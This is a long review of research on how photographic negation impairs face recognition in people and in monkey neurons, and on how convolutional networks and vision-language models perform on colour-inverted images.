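The two-octave band with the highest efficiency runs from about 2 to 9 cycles per face width, but accuracy could still peak at higher frequencies. Vida and Maurer note that the information that distinguishes faces increases with spatial frequency, and that people use the highest frequencies poorly. Someone could therefore be more accurate in a higher band, where more information is available, and more efficient in a lower one. This may explain part of the gap between Gold and colleagues' peak and that of Hayes and colleagues, but probably not all of it, because the available information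 in Gold and colleagues' set changed only slowly from band to band.

The ideal observer sets a demanding standard because it is given the ten exact pictures, including their size and position. Its success shows only that those ten pictures differ, and a very blurred face may still contain nothing that would identify the same person in another photograph, with different lighting or from another angle. Human efficiency might be low partly because people store what stays the same about a person and discard details specific to one picture. This objection applies less to the comparison between faces and letters, because the ideal observer had the same advantage with both.

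Gold and colleagues tested several other explanations for that difference. Swapping the average power spectra of faces and letters lowered overall efficiency but largely preserved how it varied with frequency. People were about equally efficient at detecting faces and letters in noise, so the difference arose in identifying which face or letter was shown. Replacing the ten unfiltered answer pictures with filtered ones did not improve performance. Most of these checks used only one participant, but their results were consistent.

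In Gold and colleagues' main experiment, the noise covered all frequencies even when the face occupied only two octaves. Noise outside the band makes no difference to the ideal observer. As a check, they confined the noise to the same two octaves as the picture. One person's efficiency with letters hardly changed, but efficiency with filtered faces rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.5. This person had evidently been unable to ignore irrelevant frequencies when looking at faces. If people in general have the same difficulty, the reversed coarse tones of a negative could spoil recognition even though the fine detail is intact.

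### Neurons in monkeys

In monkeys, the same brain cells can respond to very different frequency bands of one face. Rolls, Baylis and Leonard (1985), in *Role of low and high spatial frequencies*, studied neurons that respond mainly to faces, in the cortex along the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the side of the brain. When they gradually lowered the cutoff of a low-pass filter, the average neuron's response fell to half its maximum at 3.3 cycles per face. When they raised the cutoff of a high-pass filter, the response fell to half its maximum at 29.7 cycles per face. The two cutoffs are 3.2 octaves apart, so many neurons responded to both a blurred face and a face made of fine edges, even though the two images shared no frequencies.

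A low-pass face includes several octaves, so these results could not show which octave mattered. In 1987, Rolls and colleagues therefore showed three macaques faces filtered to single octaves. The animals earned fruit juice by licking when they saw anything except a square, which kept them looking at the screen. The researchers tested 48 neurons, each of which responded at least twice as strongly to the face that excited it most as to any other kind of object.

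The most effective octaves were 4 to 8, 8 to 16 and 16 to 32 cycles per face, while 2 to 4 and 32 to 64 were partly effective. With the best single octave, the typical neuron fired 30 times a second for its preferred face and 19 times a second for a less preferred one, so even one octave preserved some of the difference between individuals. These neurons responded to more bands than the two people could use in Gold and colleagues' one-octave test, but a neuron can respond to a face without supplying enough information to pick one face out of ten. Rolls and colleagues also left each octave at its natural contrast, so a weak response to fine detail may partly reflect the low contrast of faces at that scale.

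The researchers then asked whether a neuron's response to a whole face equals the sum of its responses to the separate octaves. For most neurons, the response to the whole face was much smaller than the sum. This was still true when the researchers reduced the contrast to a quarter of its normal value, which suggests that the limit on how fast a neuron can fire was not the cause. Recognition experiments that test one band at a time may be misleading because the effect of a band can similarly depend on what else is in the picture.

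In the 1985 experiments, some neurons responded less to a high-pass face after the researchers restored some of its low frequencies, especially if the face was not the neuron's preferred one. Rolls and colleagues took this as a sign that certain frequency bands inhibit these cells. Such inhibition could explain how the coarse part of a negative interferes with recognition of its fine part, though the evidence for it comes from ordinary positive faces.

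## Why negation harms faces more than most objects

The broad light and dark areas of a face come from both shading and pigmentation. Shading occurs because light falls unevenly on the brow, nose and cheeks, while pigmentation makes skin, hair and eyes differ in lightness under any lighting. A negative reverses both, so the finding that negation does its harm at low spatial frequencies can't show which one people need. Most explanations since 1972 have been based mainly on one or the other. A 2009 proposal concerns which areas around the eyes are lighter and which are darker, and this depends on both shading and pigmentation.

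A colour negative reverses hue as well as lightness, but the change in hue does not seem to matter. *Contrast Negation and the Importance of the Eye Region for Holistic Representations* (Sormaz, Andrews and Young) describes an experiment in which Kemp and colleagues (1996) reversed the two separately. Reversing lightness made faces harder to recognise, but reversing hue did not.

### Shading

Kemp and colleagues attributed the difficulty of recognizing faces in negatives to shading, a version of the older idea that viewers misread shadows. People expect light to come from above, but a negative of a face lit from above looks roughly like a face lit from below, because the dark areas near the chin become bright. Bruce and Langton point out that no lamp could produce such a picture. Lowering a lamp hardly changes the relative brightness around the edge of the face, whereas negation reverses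 it there too. A viewer who tried to work out the shape of the face from these greys would get it wrong.

Johnston, Hill and Carman (1992) found some evidence that people use shading to recognise faces. Turning a face upside down impaired recognition less when the face was lit from below. Once inverted, such a face appears to be lit from above, which may make its shape easier to recover. Lighting direction evidently affects recognition, but reversed shading may still account for only a small part of the difficulty with negatives.

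A 1990 experiment by Kemp and two colleagues suggests that pigmentation is not the whole explanation either. People were worse at judging whether a face's features had moved out of place when they saw the face in negative. Bruce and Langton argue that the lightness of hair and skin should not matter for this task.

### Pigmentation

Bruce and Langton separated the effects of shading and pigmentation by removing the pigmentation. A laser measured about 20,000 points on the head of each of several men, who wore a stocking over their hair. A computer then drew each head as a smooth matte surface, lit from above and slightly to the left, so negating the pictures reversed only the shading. People from a university psychology department tried to identify four of their colleagues from the scans, which showed each head from five angles. Another group did the same task with ordinary photographs. The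 table gives the results for upright pictures.

| Task | Pictures | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell two men apart, first pair | Scans | 93.0% | 86.0% |
| Tell two men apart, second pair | Scans | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Sort four men into two pairs | Scans | 82.3% | 76.0% |
| Familiar people called familiar | Scans | 79.4% | 69.7% |
| Strangers called familiar | Scans | 15.3% | 10.3% |
| Familiar people called familiar | Photographs | 92.1% | 84.2% |
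| Strangers called familiar | Photographs | 6.7% | 8.3% |

Negation had no statistically reliable effect on how accurately people told the scanned men apart. The tests could have detected a large effect, because turning the scans upside down lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

When people judged whether a head was familiar, negation made them recognize fewer of their colleagues in both photographs and scans. With scans, it also made them less likely to call a stranger familiar, so they had only become more reluctant to answer "familiar". Bruce and Langton corrected for this with d′, which measures how well people separate two categories regardless of which answer they prefer. Negation lowered d′ from 3.1 to 2.6 for photographs but left it at 2.1 for scans.

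Bruce and Langton concluded that reversed pigmentation causes most of the difficulty in identifying negatives. Their comparison is not decisive, because negation reduced correct recognition of familiar people by about as much with scans as with photographs. The difference between them therefore depends on how often people mistook strangers for colleagues, and the two groups had only 16 and 12 participants. Most of the other scan tests also showed a small loss with negatives. Shading may therefore contribute, but probably not enough to explain the loss of about 40 percentage points with famous faces.

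The scans also lacked visible hair and natural eyes, so missing shapes might explain the result instead of missing pigmentation. But Bruce and Langton cite earlier work that used photographs of people with their eyes closed and their hair under a swimming cap. The photographs were much easier to recognise than scans of the same people, although neither showed the shapes of the hair and eyes.

Russell and colleagues (2006) had people match faces that differed in shape but had pigmentation too similar to help tell them apart. According to *Misaligned and Polarity-Reversed Faces Determine Face-specific Capacity Limits*, negation had little or no effect on this task. The faces had visible pigmentation, so the result avoids the main weakness of the scans. It suggests that negation does most harm when viewers need pigmentation to distinguish one person from another.

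Other studies confirm that pigmentation carries a lot of information about identity. Sormaz and colleagues cite work by Burton and others in 2005, who averaged many photographs of the same person to remove most of the variation in lighting. Most of these averages remained recognisable even after the researchers had warped them to the shape of an average face. Bruce and Langton also report that people identify outline drawings of famous faces poorly, but identify drawings almost as well as photographs if the artist fills in the dark areas.

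Pigmentation also helps explain why negation affects some judgements more than others. White (2001) found that negation impaired matching of expressions much less than matching of identities. Expression depends mainly on the shapes of the eyes and mouth, and negation leaves their edges in place. White's result is further evidence against Galper's explanation based on expression.

Shading seems to matter more for judging a person's sex. When 16 people classified laser scans of eight men and eight women, negation did not change their accuracy with upright heads, but it slowed their correct answers from 871 to 984 milliseconds for women and from 870 to 918 for men. Bruce and Langton suggest that people can still work out shape under impossible lighting, but more slowly. In earlier work with photographs, negation had also lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Bruce and Langton find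 this drop puzzling, since light or dark hair does not distinguish men from women, and suggest that reversed tones may make it harder to judge features such as eyebrow thickness.

### The eyes

In *Natural Contrast Statistics Facilitate Human Face Categorization*, Liu-Shuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how often the eyes are darker than the skin in 700 photographs of people from seven ethnic groups, in varied poses and lighting. The area around the left eye was darker than the left cheek in all but a small minority of the photographs.

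Gilad and colleagues proposed in 2009 that the brain builds its description of a face around this stable relationship. To test this, they made composite faces that were negative everywhere except around the eyes. People recognised these composites about 90 per cent as often as the normal photographs. Explanations based only on shading or pigmentation do not predict such a large recovery, because both remain reversed over most of the picture.

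Sormaz and colleagues tested whether restoring other parts of the face to positive would help as much as restoring the eyes. They showed 32 famous faces to five groups of eight people and, like Gilad and colleagues, scored only the faces that each person knew. People named 43.8 per cent of full negatives and 75.7 per cent of composites with positive eyes. They named 50.6 per cent with a positive forehead, 49.0 per cent with a positive nose and 56.6 per cent with a positive mouth, none reliably better than for full negatives. Restoring the eyes helped less than in Gilad and colleagues' study, perhaps because Sormaz and colleagues restored a plain rectangle with visible borders instead of blending the eyes into the face, as Gilad and colleagues had.

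A positive pair of eyes might simply be recognisable by itself. Sormaz and colleagues tested this with 40 new participants and several altered versions of the same faces:

| Picture | Faces named |
|---|---|
| Full negative | 47.8% |
| Negative with positive eye region | 72.4% |
| Positive eye region alone | 41.9% |
| Positive eye region on an outline of the head | 36.4% |
| Negative with eye region replaced by grey | 34.9% |

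People recognized faces from positive eyes alone no better than from full negatives, and removing the misleading negative eyes did not improve recognition either. Viewers of the composites must have used both the eyes and the rest of the face.

They could have done so by treating the two parts as separate clues. If people can identify 41.9 per cent of faces from the eyes alone and 34.9 per cent from the rest of the face, and the two clues work independently, people with both should identify about 62 per cent. This rough calculation is not from Sormaz and colleagues. Recognition of their composites was 10 percentage points higher than this estimate, but with eight people per group that gap could be due to chance.

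A further experiment gives better evidence that viewers combined the parts into a single face. Sormaz and colleagues placed the positive eyes beside the negative face instead of inside it. Recognition was 52.9 per cent, compared with 71.5 per cent for the usual composites, although both contained the same parts.

The last experiment tested whether the normal-looking eyes had to be the person's own. Composites scored 81.0 per cent with eyes from the same photograph and 71.7 per cent with eyes from another photograph of the same person, a difference too small to be reliable. With someone else's eyes they scored 39.9 per cent, slightly below the 45.5 per cent for full negatives. Sormaz and colleagues concluded that the normal order of light and dark in the eyes is not enough if the eyes are another person's.

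That conclusion may be too strong. Someone else's eyes restore the normal order but also give wrong information about identity. If viewers fuse the parts into one face, they may see a third person. The wrong identity information could then cancel a real benefit from the normal order. A fairer test would use eyes with normal polarity that carry little information about any particular person.

It is still unclear how positive eyes make the negative part of the face more useful, and Sormaz and colleagues call this an enigma. The eyes also don't account for all of the harm from negation, since people still recognised fewer composites than normal photographs.

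### Telling faces from other things

All these experiments measured how well people recognise individuals or judge their sex or expression. Liu-Shuang and colleagues studied a more basic ability, distinguishing faces from everything else. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 30 people who watched 12 pictures a second. Most pictures showed animals, plants, buildings or manufactured objects, but every eighth was a face. Faces therefore appeared 1.5 times a second, and brain activity at that rate indicates that the brain responds differently to faces than to the other pictures.

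One group of 15 saw normal pictures and another saw negatives. The researchers raised or lowered the contrast in 14 steps, from 0.8 to 100 per cent of its full value. The response to normal faces appeared at 5.1 per cent and reached full strength at 22.6 per cent, compared with 10.8 and 69 per cent for negative faces. The negative group also saw normal pictures at full contrast, and their response to faces was 47 per cent weaker with negatives.

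The activity at 12 times a second, which reflects the response to pictures of all kinds, was equally strong for positives and negatives at full contrast. It appeared at 1.7 per cent contrast with positives but only at 3.5 per cent with negatives, so negation has some effect on vision in general, though its effect on the response to faces was much larger.

The figure of 69 per cent is less certain than the others. The researchers defined full strength as the point where a response no longer differed reliably from the response to normal faces at full contrast. The response to negatives eventually reached full strength by that definition, yet it was 47 per cent weaker in the direct comparison at full contrast. The contrast steps were also coarse, each almost one and a half times the one before. It is safer to conclude that negation weakens the response and that the response needs more contrast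 to develop.

People may see a negative face clearly and still struggle to recognise it, or even to register it as a face. *Reversing the Luminance Polarity of Control Faces* describes an experiment in which people adjusted one face's contrast until it appeared to match another's. Faces that were both negative and upside down needed less physical contrast to match a normal face, possibly because dark areas affect perceived contrast more than bright ones do.

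### Horizontal structure

In a face, many of the most useful waves have horizontal stripes, because the eyebrows, eyes and mouth form dark bands between lighter areas of skin. *Horizontal face information is the main gateway* (Dumont, Roux-Sibilon and Goffaux, 2024) tested whether negation does the most harm to this horizontal information.

Each of the 21 participants judged whether two different photographs showed the same actor, using ten actors whom that participant knew well. The researchers filtered the faces to keep stripes near one of six angles, and showed them normally, upside down or in negative. They scored performance with d′, rescaled so that one unit equals one standard deviation across the results. Negation lowered performance by about 0.5 units with vertical stripes and 1.7 with horizontal ones. The drop from inversion increased in almost the same way, from 1.2 to 2.3.

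Dumont and colleagues assumed that inversion mainly disrupts the shape of a face and negation mainly disrupts its surface, and concluded that horizontal structure gives people access to both. A simpler possibility is that people recognised normal faces best from horizontal stripes, so any change that badly disrupts recognition might reduce performance most for those stripes. The result is consistent with the idea that people rely on the sequence of light and dark bands from forehead to chin, but it does not distinguish that idea from an explanation based on pigmentation.

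Inversion did more harm than negation in this experiment, whereas Bruce and Langton found the opposite with famous faces. Dumont and colleagues suggest that filtering removed some of the pigmentation, so there was less for negation to disrupt.

### Objects other than faces

Negation seems to impair perception of faces far more than of many other kinds of object. Sormaz and colleagues cite Subramaniam and Biederman (1997) and Nederhouser and colleagues (2007) as evidence. Nederhouser and colleagues state in their title that the harmful effect is "unique to faces, not objects". According to the 2021 review of luminance polarity, however, it is unclear whether the difficulty is specific to faces.

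A fair comparison needs objects that resemble one another as closely as faces do. Vuong and colleagues (2005) came closer to this by using negation to study the role of surface pigmentation in both faces and Greebles, computer-generated figures that share the same general arrangement of parts. Sormaz and colleagues cite the study as further evidence that negation disrupts recognition of faces more than of other things. If so, close resemblance cannot fully explain the effect, but people also have a lifetime's experience with faces and not with Greebles, which could account for the difference.

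The need for fine discrimination seems neither sufficient nor necessary for negation to impair face perception. Bruce and Langton's laser scans showed smooth, similar heads that were hard to tell apart, yet negation did little harm. Telling a face from a building or an animal requires much less fine discrimination, yet negation nearly halved the brain's response to faces in the experiment by Liu-Shuang and colleagues. A brain response is not the same as a recognition score, but together the two results make it unlikely that difficulty alone explains the impairment.

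Pigmentation is a better candidate, but many other objects are pigmented too. Liu-Shuang and colleagues suggest that faces suffer more because their pattern of light and dark is unusually constant and people have a lifetime's practice with it. Eyes are nearly always darker than cheeks, so a visual system can safely come to rely on that order. A mug may be lighter or darker than its table, so polarity is little help in recognizing it.

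A constant pattern of light and dark is probably not enough to make a category hard to recognise in negative. Traffic signs also have fixed colours, yet people read them almost perfectly in negative. Signs differ in outline and in their symbols, so a driver can identify them from edges alone. Negation may do the most harm when a category has a constant pattern of light and dark and its members differ in subtle tones. To test this, researchers would need another category with both properties, and participants with long experience of it.

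### Neurons and polarity

Recordings from monkeys do not clearly show whether face cells depend on polarity. Rolls and Baylis (1986), in *Size and contrast have only small effects on the responses to faces*, examined 900 neurons in and around the superior temporal sulcus of two macaques and found 92 that responded mainly to faces. They tested 34 of these with changes in contrast and report that the neurons responded to negative as well as positive faces. Even at a contrast of 0.26, the neurons on average gave more than half their maximum response.

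Rolls and Baylis took the responses to negatives as evidence that the neurons do not simply detect local edges. The responses of early visual neurons can depend on which side of an edge is lighter, so negation should change them. Rolls and Baylis also noted that people recognise negative faces well above chance, so face cells should show some tolerance of negation.

In contrast, Ohayon, Freiwald and Tsao (2012) found face cells that are sensitive to which parts of a face are lighter or darker than others. Sormaz and colleagues report that these neurons responded more strongly when regions other than the eyes had their usual order of brightness, such as a forehead lighter than the nose. This supports the idea that the brain uses such relationships, but suggests that the relationships it uses are not confined to the eyes. In people, however, restoring normal contrast to the forehead or nose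 alone made no reliable difference.

The two sets of recordings can both be right. A neuron may respond to a negative face but less strongly than to a positive one, or it may respond equally to both and still carry too little information to identify the person. Some cells may also tolerate negation while others do not. Their combined response to negatives would then be weaker but would not disappear, which is what Liu-Shuang and colleagues found in people. Scalp recordings cannot show whether such a mixture is the cause.

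### Practice with negatives

If people depend on polarity because they have seen so many normal faces, practice with negatives might reduce the difficulty. Liu-Shuang and colleagues cite studies in which negation disrupted infants' preference for looking at faces, so the dependence begins early. But infants already have some experience with faces, so these studies do not show whether the dependence is learned.

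Participants in the experiment by Dumont and colleagues remained clearly worse with negative faces than with normal ones despite a few hours of practice. They first trained on normal, inverted and negative faces until they averaged at least 75 per cent correct across the three kinds. They then made 1,260 judgements over several sessions, a third of them on negatives, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They also saw reminders of the actors' normal faces during breaks.

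People may be able to adjust somewhat in the short term. In pilot work, participants struggled to do better than chance when the three kinds of picture appeared in random order, so Dumont and colleagues grouped the pictures by kind into blocks of 14 trials. Knowing what kind of picture to expect, or seeing several in a row, may have helped. But the researchers averaged performance over the whole test, so their results cannot show whether negation impaired performance less as the test went on, or whether weeks of practice would remove the impairment.

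## Neural networks tested on negative images

It is hard to find out how much of people's difficulty with negatives comes from experience, because experimenters can't control which faces a person grows up seeing. They can, however, choose every picture used to train a neural network, including whether any are negatives. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained networks only on ordinary pictures and then tested them on negatives. Like Jo and Bengio, they wanted to know whether a high test score meant that a network had learned what its pictures show.

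Engineers often check networks with small shifts, rotations or changes of colour, which leave most pixels close to their original values. Hosseini and colleagues considered negation a better check of whether a network had learned an object's structure, because it changes most pixels greatly without moving any edges.

### Digits, objects and traffic signs

The tests used three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains pictures of animals and vehicles, split into the same numbers. The third dataset covers 43 kinds of German traffic sign, with 39,209 images for training and 12,630 for testing. The researchers also made a greyscale version of this dataset.

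The networks were small. LeNet-5, a design from 1998, classified the digits, and versions of VGG shortened to between five and nine layers classified the objects and signs. The researchers also tested ten people on the signs.

| Pictures | Who classified them | Ordinary | Negative | Above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | LeNet-5 | 99.21% | 34.65% | 72% |
| Objects | 5-layer network | 78.24% | 38.55% | 58% |
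| Objects | 9-layer network | 84.01% | 47.88% | 49% |
| Colour signs | 8-layer network | 98.54% | 12.66% | 91% |
| Grey signs | 8-layer network | 98.12% | 12.29% | 91% |
| Colour signs | Ten people | 98.48% | 97.31% | 1% |
| Grey signs | Ten people | 98.00% | 96.41% | 2% |

The last column, calculated from their figures, divides the drop in accuracy by the difference between the ordinary score and chance. Chance is about 10 per cent for digits and objects and 3.76 per cent for signs. By this measure, the network lost nearly all of its accuracy above chance on signs, while people lost almost none.

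Reversed hue cannot be the main cause, because the network did just as badly with grey signs. Its errors on negative digits were also uneven. LeNet-5 classified far too many digits as "4" or "6", although it still recognised some correctly.

### How a network can miss a reversed edge

A small calculation, not taken from Hosseini and colleagues, shows how negation can disrupt a CNN. Suppose one of its learned grids covers two neighbouring pixels and has the weights −1 and +1, so that it subtracts the left pixel from the right. Where brightness rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the result is +0.6. In the negative, the same pixels are 0.7 and 0.1, and the result is −0.6. CNNs usually replace results below zero with zero before passing them on, so the grid responds strongly to the edge in the original but not at all in the negative. If the network has a grid with the opposite weights, that grid would respond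 to the edge in the negative, but its output goes into a different map and the next layer treats it as a different pattern.

The negative still contains all the information the network needs. Call the pixels under a grid x, the weights w, their sum S, and the constant that the network adds b. The grid's response to an ordinary picture is w·x + b. Now give another grid the weights −w and the constant b + S, and show it the negative, 1 − x. Its response is −w·(1 − x) + b + S, which simplifies to w·x + b. For any network that does well on ordinary pictures, there is thus a twin, differing only in its first layer, that does equally well on negatives. (Small differences can arise at the picture's border, where programs usually add a margin of zeros.)

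Negatives are not inherently harder for a network of this design, so its failure on them must come from what it learned in training. When Hosseini and colleagues trained networks on negatives from the start, the networks learned to recognise negatives well but remained poor at recognising ordinary pictures.

### Depth and variety

Increasing network depth from five to nine layers raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points on negative images of objects and by 5.8 points on ordinary images. Hosseini and colleagues took this as a sign that deeper networks capture the important features better. But the accuracy gap between the two kinds of image only shrank from 39.7 to 36.1 points.

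They gave more weight to variety in the training pictures. Birds in CIFAR-10 come in many colours, so a network must learn to ignore colour to some extent to put them all in one class. Signs of one kind all have the same colours, so the network has no reason to ignore colour. This would explain why negation impaired recognition least for the objects and most for the signs. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it, because the collections also differ in number of classes and kind of picture.

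Adding variety to the training set can lower accuracy on negatives. When Hosseini and colleagues added shifted and mirrored copies of the digits, accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at about 99 per cent, but accuracy on negatives fell from 34.65 to 12.38 per cent, barely above chance. Several repetitions gave similar results. Accuracy on negatives also tended to get worse as training went on, although accuracy on ordinary test images did not. More training on ordinary images seems to have made the networks more dependent on ordinary polarity.

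It is unclear why shifting and mirroring hurt performance on negatives so much. Mirroring is an odd choice for digits, because a mirrored 2 or 7 is no longer a normal digit, but this does not explain why only the negatives suffered. The result does show that adding one kind of variety to the training images can make a network more fragile in another respect, and that the ordinary test score does not reveal this.

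### Adding negatives to the training set

Networks can learn to recognise negatives by training on them. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues further trained networks that had learned from ordinary pictures, using negatives alone. The more negatives they used, the better the networks recognised new negatives, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell.

In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network that learns to ignore polarity for some objects also ignores it for others. They trained an eight-layer network on all the ordinary pictures plus the negatives of nine classes, then tested it on negatives of the tenth, repeating this for each class. The network recognised 97.7 per cent of the negative digits and 75.8 per cent of the negative objects, compared with 28.3 and 38.7 per cent when it had trained on no negatives.

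These scores somewhat overstate how well the network recognises negatives of new pictures. The researchers made the negatives for this test from the training pictures, so the network had already seen each picture in positive. It classified all the positives correctly, so reversing the polarity caused it to misclassify about a quarter of the objects. Even so, it had learned something about negatives in general that it could apply to a class it had never seen in negative.

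The network could do this only with batch normalisation, a step that adjusts the values entering each layer so that their mean and spread stay fixed across a small batch of pictures. Without it, accuracy on the tenth class was 0 per cent for digits and 15.6 per cent for objects. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation helps because it was designed to cope with shifts in the values that layers receive. Another likely explanation for the score of exactly zero is that every negative in the training set belonged to one of the other nine classes, so the network could learn that a negative is never, say, a 9.

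The researchers also trained one network to sort ordinary digits into ten classes and letters from A to J into ten more, and showed it the letters in both polarities. With only 10 to 100 negative letters in the training set, the network recognised none of the negative digits. It may have learned a similar false lesson, that anything negative is a letter. With 10,000 negative letters it recognised 99 per cent of the negative digits, and with the full set 99.8 per cent.

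Hosseini and colleagues trained a network on letters in both polarities and then only on ordinary digits, and it still recognised 95.4 per cent of negative digits. Training on random static and its negatives did not help it recognise negative digits. With 10,000 negative digits in the training set, the network did better on the remaining classes when those negatives came from eight classes than when they came from four. This is better evidence that variety matters than the comparison between collections, because the number of negatives stayed the same.

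### Did the networks lack the concepts?

In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues conjectured that standard training does not teach networks to generalise concepts. A large network can memorise its whole training set. New pictures from the same collection tend to resemble some of the training pictures, so the network can classify them by resemblance. A negative is very different from all the training pictures, so this method fails.

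Hosseini and colleagues argued that people, by contrast, notice when a sign's normal colours are missing and look for whatever still sets the sign apart. An octagon, for example, must be a stop sign because no other sign in the set has that shape. They illustrated this reasoning with made-up shapes but did not test whether their participants used it. It also works for only a few of the signs. Speed limit signs are all round and differ only in their numbers, so people must also have read the numbers in negative.

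Based on this result, the researchers warned that an attacker who knows nothing about a network can fool it by changing pictures in ways that leave them easy for people to recognize. They called such pictures semantic adversarial examples. Earlier adversarial examples relied on changes too small for people to notice, whereas a negative looks very different from the original.

Their own later experiments weaken the claim about concepts. In 2018 they built three versions of the network, each with 99.5 per cent accuracy on ordinary digits:

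| Training pictures | Ordinary digits | Negative digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 99.5% | 28.3% |
| Ordinary and negative, correct labels | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Ordinary and negative, negatives labelled one digit too high | 99.5% | 0% |

The third network learned to label a light 3 on a dark background as a 3 and its negative as a 4, and it applied this rule correctly to 99.5 per cent of new negatives. It scored 0 per cent on negative digits when marked against the correct labels, but it clearly responded to their shape. A version for photographs, which had to label a negative car as a bird, gave the learned label for 75.7 per cent of new negatives. To do so, it had to identify what negative cars have in common and distinguish them from ordinary cars.

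Hosseini and colleagues concluded that CNNs do not automatically prefer shape to colour but can learn to do so. Their results also suggest a more modest reading of the 2017 experiment. A training set with no negatives contains no evidence about whether polarity matters. A rule that recognises a 3 in either polarity fits the training pictures as well as a rule that recognises it only in the polarity shown, and most networks learned something closer to the second rule. This is a limitation if the network is later given reversed pictures, but a network with this limitation can still have learned a good deal about shape.

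Another early test gave a more favourable result for networks. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and compared its response to one picture with its responses to two others, one with the same shape and one with the same colour. The network matched by shape 68 per cent of the time on one set of pictures and 97 per cent on another. This is consistent with the results with negatives, because a network may respond more similarly to two pictures of the same shape than to two of the same colour and still fail to name an object when every edge has changed polarity. Success with negatives does not prove that a network uses shape either, because a negative also keeps the fine pattern of fur or feathers, with light and dark reversed.

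### Is negation a fair test?

Jo and Bengio had this experiment in mind when they objected that people also find negatives hard to recognize. Hayes and colleagues had found that negation impairs human recognition at lower frequencies, where ordinary photographs have most of their power. A network that fails on negatives may therefore be no worse than a human viewer.

The human evidence behind this comes from faces, but none of the collections in the 2017 experiment consists of faces, and negation seems to impair recognition of other objects less. In *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed people grey computer models with no surface markings. Negation impaired people's ability to tell a human head from a monkey's more than their ability to tell a camel from an elephant.

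The objection fails for traffic signs because people lost between 1 and 2 percentage points while the network lost 86, and no plausible error in the human measurement could explain a difference that large.

The test was nevertheless easy for people, because they had a reference picture of every sign in front of them and could compare shapes and symbols directly. Signs also have bold outlines and few tones, and people are used to reversed print. The paper does not report how many signs each person judged or whether there was a time limit. The result shows that a sign in negative keeps enough information for a person to classify it, but not that a driver would recognise it at a glance.

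The reference pictures were only partly an unfair advantage. The network had trained on more than 30,000 examples of its own, and without the pictures, people who had never seen German signs would not have known the classes. But only people could consult their examples while deciding. Hosseini and colleagues mention a type of network that compares each new picture with a small set of stored examples, which would have matched the human task more closely, but they did not test one.

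They did not test people on digits or objects either. This hardly matters for digits, because MNIST digits are white strokes on black, and the negatives that the network failed on look like ordinary handwriting in dark ink on paper. People are more familiar with this version than with the originals and surely read it without trouble.

CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and many show animals, whose markings and shading are reversed in a negative. The nine-layer network lost 43 per cent of its score on negatives of these photographs. People in Bruce and Langton's experiment lost 41 per cent of theirs on negatives of famous faces. If people found negative CIFAR-10 images as hard as negative faces, the network's loss would not be specific to machines. People probably find them much easier, but without a human score, nobody can say how much of the network's loss exceeds what people would lose.

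Jo and Bengio also objected that the object networks were out of date. The best of them reached 84 per cent on ordinary pictures, while Jo and Bengio's own networks regularly reached 95. They did not report how their networks did on negatives. If the trend from five to nine layers continued linearly, a network with 95 per cent on ordinary pictures would get about 66 per cent on negatives. This is a rough projection from small networks, but it suggests that higher ordinary accuracy would have narrowed the gap without closing it.

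### Colour inversion in vision-language models

By 2026, people were using vision-language models (VLMs) to interpret pictures. A VLM takes a picture and a written question and answers in words, and it is trained on far more kinds of picture than a single collection of signs or digits contains. In *VLM-RobustBench*, published in March 2026, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini tested such models with 49 alterations, including colour inversion, which is the same as negation.

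Their main comparison covered nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3), so the results may not carry over to larger commercial models. Each model answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, mostly about what is in a picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a harder set of exam-style questions with ten options each.

Seven of the alterations are simply on or off. The table shows how far they lowered the nine models' average accuracy, in percentage points.

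| Alteration | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic contrast adjustment | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Removal of colour | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Swapping the red, green and blue channels | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Evening out the distribution of brightness | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Mirroring left to right | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Mirroring top to bottom | 10.3 | 4.2 |

On MMBench, average accuracy fell from about 88 to 78 per cent with inverted pictures. Only a few other alterations reduced accuracy more, chiefly enlarging the picture at the highest setting, which lowered it by up to 34 points. Making pictures much darker lowered it by only 1.6 points.

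Saxena and colleagues report that inversion and top-to-bottom mirroring consistently turned between 10 and 15 per cent of MMBench answers from right to wrong across the nine models. They do not list a separate inversion score for each model, but the results were consistent, so one very weak model does not account for the average. For inversion, a mean of 12.1 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong and 1.7 per cent from wrong to right, so the errors were mostly real losses rather than random changes of answer.

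Inversion lowered accuracy on MMMU-Pro by only 1.4 points, about a seventh of the drop on MMBench. Saxena and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that perception depends on absolute colour relationships and reasoning does not. But the models also made much less use of the pictures in MMMU-Pro. Removing the pictures lowered accuracy by only 11.9 points, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. Inversion therefore removed about 12 per cent of the benefit of having a picture on MMMU-Pro and about 22 per cent on MMBench, which is less than a twofold difference. Even that difference is uncertain, because 1.4 points is only about seven questions per model.

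A larger problem is that inversion can change the correct answer. If a question asks for the colour of a red car, the inverted picture shows a cyan car, and a model that answers "cyan" is describing the picture correctly. The researchers kept the answer key fixed for all alterations, and they do not describe removing questions about colour or say how many there are. Averaged over all the alterations, performance fell most in two MMBench categories, one on comparing the attributes of things and one on the style of a picture. Inversion leaves the answers to some of these questions unchanged, since two cars of the same colour still match in a negative, but it may change others, because an inverted photograph might reasonably count as a different style.

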